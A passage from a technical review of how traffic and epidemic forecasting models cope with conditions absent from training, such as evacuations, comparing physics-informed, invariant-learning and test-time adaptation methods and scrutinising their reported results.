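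The lemma also requires more than overall symmetry. If G is usually −2 mph when traffic moves at 60 mph and +2 mph when it moves at 30 mph, it can be symmetric overall, yet a flexible model that receives only current speeds will learn both corrections. RDGCN is partly protected because it uses only differences in speed, so when all neighbours move at the same speed, it makes the same correction at 60 mph as at 30 mph.

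The assumption that F still holds is hardest to defend in an evacuation. Under contraflow, when authorities open inbound lanes to outbound traffic, the neighbour that used to be ahead of a sensor is behind it, but the model still applies the old weights. When a ramp closes, the model keeps a link that no longer carries vehicles. Opening a shoulder lane lets a road carry more traffic before it slows down, which changes how a jam at one sensor affects the next. Drivers' behaviour may change too. RDGCN's diffusion term assumes that drivers turn off to avoid congestion, which is harder when the alternatives are also full. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this changes the best weights for RDGCN.

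Some traffic equations should hold better than others in conditions absent from training. An equation that counts vehicles should still hold, because vehicles enter or leave the road between two sensors only at ramps, whatever the conditions. RDGCN's equation instead describes typical traffic behaviour, so it is not guaranteed to hold.

### Epidemic equations work better when their rates can change

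Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence against a fixed F for influenza. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, they point out that transmission varies considerably with the season, so a model with constant rates makes systematic errors and predicts peaks poorly. SIRGCN learns its rates in winter and summer and uses them unchanged in spring and autumn.

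Su and colleagues compared forecasters on simulated epidemics and on US influenza data from 2022 to 2025, one region at a time. One of these, EINN, is a neural network trained with a penalty for violating an epidemic equation. They tested it with SIRS, a version of SIR in which immunity wears off, and with SEIRm, which has different disease stages. Their own model, EpiNode, also uses SIRS but lets the rates of transmission, recovery and immunity loss change over time within set limits. The table gives the RMSE for five of the models.

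| Model | Simulated SIRS epidemic with changing rates | Real influenza |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, no epidemic equation | 0.8179 | 0.0216 |
| LSTM, no epidemic equation | 0.1310 | 0.0224 |
| EINN with SIRS | 0.0247 | 0.0302 |
| EINN with SEIRm | 0.1038 | 0.0425 |
| EpiNode | 0.0195 | 0.0093 |

On simulated data that followed the SIRS epidemic equations, EINN with those equations built in was far more accurate than ARIMA and the LSTM. On real influenza data, it was less accurate than both and predicted the peak 14 weeks too early. EpiNode's error on the real data was less than half of ARIMA's.

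However, EpiNode's success doesn't support leaving out G. The model extracts the seasonal cycle from past cases and repeats it into the future, which puts a long-term pattern back into the forecast. It therefore needs training data that cover the whole cycle, and the experiment does not show how well it would forecast a season absent from those data.

EpiNode also did well when its equation was wrong. On simulated epidemics without loss of immunity, its RMSE was 27% below that of the next-best model, EINN with SIRS. On epidemics with an extra stage between infection and becoming infectious, its RMSE was 63% below the next-best model's. The changing rates seem to compensate for missing parts of the equation.

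Another approach is to keep the equation and estimate new rates for each season. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) trains a network once on simulated SIR epidemics covering a range of rates. A separate statistical procedure then fits the rates to each new season's cases so far, without retraining the network. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) suggests that such a network may also perform better than a purely mechanistic model when an epidemic does not follow the equations. The paper offers this only as a possible explanation, since its real data cover a single epidemic wave.

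*Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that, for physical systems in general, the terms of an equation and the way they combine stay fixed across conditions, while the system's parameters can change. This assumption is similar to RDGCN's but weaker, because RDGCN also fixes the numerical weights. The paper reports good forecasts under unseen conditions without retraining.

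### Traffic equations help most when sensors are scarce

For traffic, the clearest benefit is in estimating current density at places without sensors, rather than in forecasting. In *When Does Physics Beat Data?*, Lazareva and Tarakanov (2026) trained a neural network for this task, with a penalty when its estimates broke the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards (LWR) equation. In this equation, vehicles are conserved and flow depends on density. The table gives the error at hidden sensors on two congested Californian motorways, relative to the true densities.

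| Method | US-101, 30% hidden | US-101, 90% hidden | I-80, 30% hidden | I-80, 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with LWR | 0.262 | 0.351 | 0.248 | 0.389 |
| Network without LWR | 0.203 | 0.569 | 0.198 | 0.527 |
| Interpolation from nearest neighbours | 0.192 | 0.445 | 0.182 | 0.432 |

The equation made estimates worse when most sensors were available, but considerably better when only a tenth of them were. Lazareva and Tarakanov also ran the kind of control that the RDGCN study lacks. They replaced the equation on US-101 with a penalty that only favours smooth estimates. This gave worse results than using no penalty, so the benefit on US-101 came from the traffic law itself.

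The advantage was less consistent on a road where traffic flowed almost freely, because the equation helps most when jams form and move. If the same holds for forecasting, an evacuation would be a better test of built-in equations than a quiet weekend. But the study trained and tested on the same stretch of road over the same hours, and its version of LWR leaves out ramps and junctions.

Su, Sarvi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalising Traffic Forecasting to Regions without Traffic Observations*, tested an LWR penalty in an actual forecaster. Their graph-based model, GenCast, forecasts up to two hours ahead in areas without any sensors. They rewrote the equation in terms of speed, because most datasets lack density:

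∂x/∂t + (2x − v) ∂x/∂l = 0

where x is speed, l is position along the road and v is the speed of free-flowing traffic. The term in brackets is the speed at which a disturbance travels. With v at 65 mph, a disturbance in traffic moving at 20 mph travels at 2 × 20 − 65 = −25 mph, which means that the jam spreads backwards.

Removing the penalty raised GenCast's error. In the main comparison on five datasets, the full model, which also uses weather data, had errors at most about 3% lower than the best competitor's and an R² of at most 0.23. The penalty is also only loosely physical, because GenCast calculates how traffic changes with position from a learned description of each location, and a step in that description doesn't correspond to a fixed distance along the road.

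In another test, adding traffic equations made almost no difference to accuracy. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Potential failures of physics-informed machine learning in traffic flow modeling*, trained neural networks with and without the equations on field data from Utah. They tried many strengths for the penalty on violating the equations. With the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards (LWR) equation, the error in density rose by 0.2% and the error in speed fell by 0.6%. A more complex equation lowered the density error by 0.5% and the speed error by 1.2%.

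Lei and colleagues partly blame the data. When sensors are sparse and readings are averaged over time, a model can appear to obey the equation without matching the real traffic. They found that all successful applications met the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy condition, a rule from numerical analysis that nothing should travel farther in one time step than the distance between adjacent measurement points. For sensors a mile apart and traffic at 65 mph, that requires a reading at least every 55 seconds.

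RDGCN uses readings taken every five minutes, and a car travelling at 65 mph would pass five sensors in that time. The model's equation uses only direct neighbours, so G, the part the equation leaves out, would include some purely physical effects.

None of these traffic studies tests an equation-based forecaster in an evacuation. Rafi and Hasan's network forecast Hurricane Milton evacuation traffic well without a built-in traffic equation, though adding one might have reduced the number of past storms it needed for training.

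## Can training or later adaptation prepare a model for a regime it has not seen?

Several methods reduce how much accuracy a graph-based forecaster loses in the year after training. The studies that propose them did not test them on a weekend or an evacuation absent from training; their closest test was on traffic from the pandemic. Some methods change how a model is trained and need no data from the new regime. Others adjust a trained model and can start only when readings from the new regime arrive.

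### Penalising unequal errors

In invariant learning, an environment is a part of the training data with its own conditions, such as free-flowing or congested traffic. The method trains a model to use relations that hold in every environment, in the hope that they will also hold in a new one. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so the model may learn a shortcut that works in common conditions but fails in rare ones.

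Risk extrapolation is a form of invariant learning that penalises a model when its errors differ between environments. If the error does not grow from light to heavy traffic, the reasoning goes, it should not grow much in even heavier traffic. *RiskTraf*, from August 2026, applies the idea in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary forecaster on vehicle counts, speeds and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector), then freeze it.
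2. Score each training window by its average occupancy minus its average speed, both in standard deviations from the mean. A high score means congestion.
3. Sort the windows by score and split them into four equal groups, which serve as the environments.
4. Train a small second network to correct the frozen forecasts, using speeds and occupancy.
5. Keep the correction only if it lowers the error on validation data.

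Leaving out two extra terms, the second network minimises

loss = L̄ + λ × (1/K) Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)²

where Lᵢ is the MAE in environment i, L̄ is the mean over all K environments, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum divided by K is the variance of the errors.

Suppose there are two environments and three possible corrections, with these invented errors in vehicles per five minutes:

| Correction | Free flow | Congestion | Mean | Variance | Loss, λ = 0.05 | Loss, λ = 0.2 |
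|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 16.25 | 20.00 |
| Q | 14 | 17 | 15.5 | 2.25 | 15.61 | 15.95 |
| R | 16 | 20 | 18 | 4 | 18.20 | 18.80 |

Ordinary training would select P, which has the lowest mean error. Either penalty favours Q, whose error is 4 vehicles higher than P's in free flow but 3 lower in congestion. The stronger penalty also ranks R above P, although R is worse in free flow and no better in congestion. A penalty on unequal errors can thus reward a model for doing badly in easy traffic. One of the extra terms in *RiskTraf* guards against this by lowering the error in the most congested environment without rewarding a higher error in the least congested one.

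The correction lowered the MAE of all 12 forecasters on all four Californian datasets in the study. It reduced the MAE of STDN, the most accurate forecaster, by 3% to 6%. The largest reductions came from forecasters that were oddly inaccurate before the correction. On one dataset, DCRNN's MAE fell from 110.81 to 25.59, while STGCN's was 19.66 without correction. Graph WaveNet's error fell by 11% to 14%, but the version tested had only 31,000 parameters, about a tenth as many as the one Wang and colleagues used.

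The choice of environments seems to matter. When the grouping ignored both speed and occupancy, Graph WaveNet's MAE on one dataset fell only from 19.65 to 19.52, while the full method lowered it to 17.43.

However, this was an ordinary test with a chronological split. Free flow and congestion both occur in the training data, so no regime was absent. *RiskTraf* also doesn't report separate errors for the two conditions, so it is unclear whether the penalty narrowed the gap between them. The correction also contains node embeddings, which may go out of date like those in other forecasters.

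### When the training data hold only one regime

With a single environment, L₁ equals L̄, so the penalty is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. Someone who has only weekday data must therefore create environments by splitting the weekday data.

Comparing groups of weekdays cannot show that a pattern common to all weekdays is absent on weekends. Suppose commuters lower the speed at a sensor by 2 mph at 7:30 every weekday, and the weekdays are split into any two groups. A model that has learned the drop has an error of 0 mph in both groups, and a model that ignores it has an error of 2 mph in both. Neither model's error differs between the groups, so the penalty is zero for both. Training therefore selects the first model, which has the lower error but will wrongly forecast the drop on Saturday.

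Invented environments are more promising when the new regime is an extreme version of a difference already in the training data. A model that has learned to keep its error stable from free flow to a normal rush hour may perform better in the heavier congestion of an evacuation. But evacuation traffic also differs in direction and time of day, and environments based on congestion alone would not cover those changes.

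Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-enhanced Invariant Prompt Learning for Urban Flow Prediction under Distribution Shifts*, describe how three earlier methods create environments:

- CaST learns a fixed set of vectors, each representing one environment. It separates the environment from the rest of the input and replaces it with the closest of these vectors.
- CauSTG trains several models in each of a fixed number of environments, then merges them into one, favouring parameters that vary little between environments.
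- STONE learns which places behave alike, then removes different sets of links between them to imitate different environments.

In all three, the researcher chooses the number of environments. Jiang and colleagues argue that too many environments add noise, while too few combine different conditions.

Their own method, MIP, does not fix the number of environments. It compares each sensor's readings with a memory of 30 learned vectors. A weighted average that favours the most similar vectors gives the "invariant" part of the input, and one that favours the least similar gives the "variant" part. During training, MIP swaps variant parts between randomly chosen sensors and times. It also penalises the variance of the errors, which should stop the forecasts from depending on the swapped parts. The final forecaster receives only the invariant part.

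The swapping may contribute little. When Jiang and colleagues varied the share of sensors involved from 5% to 95%, the error hardly changed. They attribute this to the graph, which spreads even a few swapped parts to every sensor. The penalty is also rather crude, because it compares errors across all sensors and times. Some roads are harder to forecast than others, and a model can't equalise the errors without doing worse on the easy roads.

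In the METR-LA test, the first 60% of the record was used for training and the last 30%, split into three periods of about 12 days each, for testing. Between the first and third periods, MAE an hour ahead rose 9% for MIP (from 3.28 to 3.57 mph) and 7% for GMSDR, an ordinary graph-based forecaster (from 3.27 to 3.50 mph). MIP had a lower RMSE than GMSDR in all three periods (7.11 mph overall, compared with 7.27), so it seems to have avoided some large misses. On bike trips in New York, MIP's overall MAE was lower than the best competitor's by about 1% or less. The training data for both tests included weekdays and weekends.

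### CauSTG, CaST and STONE a year later

Wang and colleagues tested the three earlier methods a year after training and compared them with Graph WaveNet and a version of it that has several graphs, or experts. Each cell gives the MAE in vehicles per five minutes, first for the training year and then for the later year.

| Dataset | CauSTG | CaST | STONE | Graph WaveNet | Graph WaveNet with experts |
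|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 18.48 → 26.82 | 17.86 → 24.23 | 17.29 → 23.52 | 14.37 → 16.14 | 14.25 → 16.02 |
| PEMS04 | 24.07 → 28.78 | 23.89 → 27.96 | 22.50 → 26.37 | 18.53 → 33.16 | 18.41 → 26.01 |
| PEMS07 | 26.16 → 29.02 | 25.87 → 28.63 | 24.95 → 27.05 | 20.10 → 33.52 | 20.05 → 26.50 |
| PEMS08 | 19.48 → 23.48 | 18.86 → 22.86 | 17.81 → 17.82 | 14.55 → 34.86 | 14.26 → 17.14 |

On three of the four datasets, CauSTG, CaST and STONE were more accurate than plain Graph WaveNet in the later year. They were less accurate in the training year, when STONE's error was 20% to 24% above Graph WaveNet's and the other two had even higher errors. On PEMS03, where conditions changed little, all three models were less accurate than Graph WaveNet in both years.

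Some PEMS08 figures need checking, because separate measurements would rarely produce such regular differences. For both CauSTG and CaST, the MAE rises by exactly 4.00 between the years and the RMSE by exactly 5.00. Their training-year MAEs are also exactly 1.00 higher than on PEMS03, while their training-year RMSEs are the same on both datasets.

ST-OOD, the same team's benchmark of six urban datasets, also covers the three methods. Wang and colleagues write that STID, the simple network with node embeddings, beats them on most tasks. In their table, however, STONE has a lower later-year MAE than STID on four of the six datasets. But the plain MLP, which is STID without the embeddings, beats STONE on four of the six. Wang and colleagues did not develop any of the three methods, but they were promoting a competing one.

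### Stability through underfitting?

A model underfits when it captures too little of the pattern in its training data. Its error is high even in familiar conditions, but may rise little in new ones because the model has learned few details that can go out of date. Wang and colleagues question whether the three methods "genuinely capture invariant features", and underfitting could explain the methods' stability on three of the datasets.

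The PEMS04 results support this explanation. From the first year to the second, the error of an LSTM with no graph rose from 23.42 to 24.26, while STONE's rose from 22.50 to 26.37. If STONE had found relations between places that last from year to year, it should have kept its slight first-year advantage over the LSTM, which ignores those relations.

The PEMS03 results match this pattern less well, because whatever kept STONE from fitting the training data closely did not make it stable there. STONE's error was 20% higher than Graph WaveNet's in the first year and then rose by 36%, while Graph WaveNet's rose by 12%. STONE's RMSE almost doubled, from 27.09 to 50.83, so some of its errors must have been very large.

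Differences between implementations add to the doubt. Jiang and colleagues found CauSTG about as accurate as STGCN on METR-LA, with overall MAEs of 3.55 and 3.53 mph. In *RiskTraf*, CauSTG's error was more than twice that of the best competing robust method on every dataset. CauSTG takes several stages to train, which may make it hard for other teams to reproduce well.

A direct check would be to shrink Graph WaveNet, or stop its training early, until its first-year error matched STONE's. If its later-year error also matched STONE's, underfitting would be enough to explain STONE's results.

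### Rehearsing a change with several graphs

Wang and colleagues make the model practise with unfamiliar relations between places during training. Their method relies on episodic training, in which the model repeatedly treats part of its own data as if it were new:

1. Divide the day into intervals in which places relate to each other as differently as possible, measured by Kendall's τ.
2. Give each interval an expert, which is its own set of node embeddings. Combining these with vectors calculated from the current readings gives a probability for every link.
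3. For each training window, leave out the expert for that interval. Mix the link probabilities of the others, with weights calculated from the readings, and adjust the weights so that the mixture comes closer to the missing expert's probabilities.
4. In use, mix all the experts and draw a graph from the result.

Suppose the morning expert gives a link a probability of 0.5, while the midday and evening experts give it 0.2 and 0.6. For a morning window, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on the other two reproduce the missing value, since 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the morning expert's value were 0.9, no mixture of the other two could reach it, because a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs. An evacuation may need link probabilities outside that range. The range can shift somewhat, because the experts' probabilities change with the readings.

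As the table above shows, the experts cut Graph WaveNet's later-year error by about a fifth on PEMS04 and PEMS07 and by half on PEMS08. They also slightly reduced its training-year error on all four datasets, while adding only 7% more parameters. Graph WaveNet with experts was more accurate than STONE in both years on every dataset.

Most of the gain came from having several graphs that depend on current readings, and episodic training added the rest. On PEMS04, the later-year error was 33.16 for plain Graph WaveNet, 27.66 for the network with experts but without episodic training, and 26.01 for the full method. On PEMS08, the corresponding errors were 34.86, 22.34 and 17.14. The unusually large losses on both datasets suggest that their sensors did not match between the two years. If so, such graphs would also help to correct the mismatch.

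The improved network still performs worse than simpler ones. On PEMS04, its later-year error is 26.01, compared with 24.26 for the LSTM. The 56.72% gain for STAEformer on PEMS07 depends on an RMSE of 23.29 and an MAE of 24.16, which is impossible because RMSE cannot be lower than MAE for the same predictions.

In the method's only test on a regime clearly absent from training, models trained on New York speeds from spring 2019 were tested on speeds from 2020, during the pandemic. The experts lowered Graph WaveNet's MAE from 6.79 to 6.50 mph, still above the LSTM's 4.50 mph. These figures are also doubtful, because the experts lowered the 2019 error by exactly 0.05 mph for all five networks in the study.

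### Editing the input of a finished model

Prompt tuning leaves a trained forecaster unchanged and trains a small network to edit its input. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting*, call their version SimpleST. In the notation used earlier,

X̃ = X + h(X)

forecast = f(X̃; graph)

where f is the frozen forecaster and h is the small network, which has less than 2% as many parameters as f. Training on recent data adjusts h to lower the error of the forecast.

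Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a change in traffic level, where h rescales the readings to the level f was trained on. Rescaling the input can't be enough on its own, because if traffic doubles and h halves the readings, f will forecast ordinary traffic, and no later step doubles the result. So h has to edit the readings in a way that makes f produce the right forecast, and such an edit may not exist if f never learned to forecast traffic like that.

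The main experiments did not involve a new regime. The researchers used the standard chronological split and tuned on the last two weeks of the training data, which came before both the validation and test periods. The experiments show that recent data can make a forecaster more accurate, but not that prompt tuning can adapt one to a new regime.

SimpleST improved modestly on ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of f on the same data. Its MAE was lower in 19 of 20 comparisons, by 0.1% to 8.8%, and higher in the other. The median reduction was 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues also added CauSTG and another invariant-learning method to the same forecasters, and neither lowered the error consistently.

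SimpleST's claimed speedup of up to 46 times is relative to CauSTG. Compared with fine-tuning, SimpleST ranged from equally fast to about 4 times as fast with two weeks of tuning data, and was up to 7.5 times as fast with one week. With one day of data, SimpleST took between half a minute and six minutes to tune MTGNN, while fine-tuning took between two and ten minutes. In an emergency, a few minutes of computing matter much less than the day spent collecting the data.

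A smaller test, closer to a sudden event, used simulated surges and irregular congestion in Tokyo's Shibuya district. With SimpleST, MTGNN's MAE was 2.13, compared with 2.27 with fine-tuning, and STG-NCDE's was 2.28, compared with 2.41. The researchers do not report the errors before tuning, so the size of the original failure is unknown. They also do not report how much of the simulated traffic they used for tuning, which would determine how soon the method could help.

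SimpleST leaves the original forecaster intact. This is useful if the new regime is temporary, because an operator can remove the edit when ordinary traffic returns.

### Correcting forecasts as outcomes arrive

Test-time calibration needs no separate tuning period. Chen and Liang (2025), in *Learning with Calibration*, correct the output of a frozen forecaster while it is in use. Their method, ST-TTC, treats each sensor's forecast as a sum of waves. For a forecast of 12 values, the slowest component is simply the average level, and faster ones describe rises and falls within the hour. The method then repeats these steps:

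1. Split the components into four groups and multiply the size of each group by 1 + a, where a starts near zero. Shift the timing of each group by an amount b.
2. Add the components together to get the corrected forecast.
3. Wait until the true values for an earlier forecast have all arrived.
4. Change a and b slightly, in the direction that would have lowered the error of that earlier forecast.

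With readings every five minutes, a one-hour forecast cannot be fully checked against the true values until an hour after it is made. A six-hour forecast, like those in the Florida hurricane studies, would delay the first correction by six hours.

Each correction is also small. Suppose ordinary traffic averages 1,000 vehicles an hour and an evacuation brings 1,500, so that *a* needs to reach 0.5. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001. Step size also depends on the error, but if each update moved *a* by about 0.0001, reaching 0.5 would take about 5,000 updates, or 17 days at five-minute intervals. With larger steps, the model would react faster but would also respond to random fluctuations, and Chen and Liang found that higher learning rates generally gave worse results.

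On six ordinary benchmarks, the method lowered errors by less than 2% in most cases and did not noticeably raise them in any. It helped more when the forecaster was trained on only the first tenth of the usual training set, where about half of the reductions exceeded 2%.

The gain can be much larger when a change is drastic and lasting. The method lowered one continually updated forecaster's MAE by a third, from 5.15 to 3.47, on a stream of energy data, but by 1.4% on a similar stream of Californian traffic data.

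Chen and Liang also tested a regime absent from training. They trained STONE on San Diego traffic from January to August 2019 and tested it on data from November and December 2020, during the pandemic. They also hid some of the original sensors and added new ones. Calibration improved STONE more than it had improved the forecasters on the ordinary benchmarks, and the gain grew with the share of new sensors. This is encouraging for long disruptions, though the test does not separate the effects of the pandemic, more than a year of ordinary change, and the new sensors.

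Weekends are harder for a method that learns gradually. It may not finish adjusting to weekend traffic until Monday, when the correction will be wrong for the morning rush. This may be one reason test-time adaptation failed to fix the weekend errors of general-purpose forecasters on San Diego vehicle counts.

### Describing sensors by their recent readings

VaryST, which Guo and colleagues published in October 2026, describes each sensor by its past week of readings instead of a node embedding. It then links each sensor to those with the most similar current descriptions, anywhere in the network, and uses them to help with the forecast. These links change with the traffic even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

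During training, VaryST hides the stretches of history that the model relies on most, which forces the model to learn from other evidence. This prepares the model for missing readings, so VaryST could help when a storm takes detectors offline, but it does not create examples of evacuation traffic.

VaryST shows that a model can be stable without underfitting. In the six-year test without updates, it was more accurate than STD-PLM in the first year, and its error rose much less over the later years. Those years were absent from training, but they contained the same weekdays and weekends as the first.

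Two features of VaryST could limit it in a sudden change. It describes each sensor using a week of readings, and on the first day of an evacuation most of those still come from ordinary traffic. It also adds a learned vector for the day of the week, so a version trained only on weekdays would have an untrained vector for Saturday.

### How soon each method could help in an evacuation

The methods that need no target data could in principle help from the first hour, while the others can't help until target data is available. These estimates assume that the method works at all on evacuation traffic.

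| Method | Data from the evacuation | Earliest help |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant learning (CauSTG, CaST, STONE, MIP and *RiskTraf*) | None for training | First hour |
| Graph experts | Current readings, as input | First hour, as the readings change |
| VaryST | Up to a week of readings, as input | First hour, then more as evacuation readings replace ordinary ones |
| ST-TTC | True values for each completed forecast | After one to six hours, in small steps |
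| SimpleST | A tuning set, of one day or more in the main tests | Second day |

Because evacuations are short, a method that needs a full day of data may miss the whole event or help only with its later part. An operator could instead tune SimpleST on a few hours of readings, but those hours would cover only one stage of the evacuation. A small network trained on readings from a Thursday afternoon, when traffic is building, might make forecasts worse on Friday night, when most people have already left.

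Combining methods could shorten the delay. An operator might train a forecaster on past hurricanes and use ST-TTC to correct its forecasts as the new storm develops. Training on past hurricanes worked for Milton from the first day. The starting forecast would be much closer to actual traffic, so small corrections might be enough.
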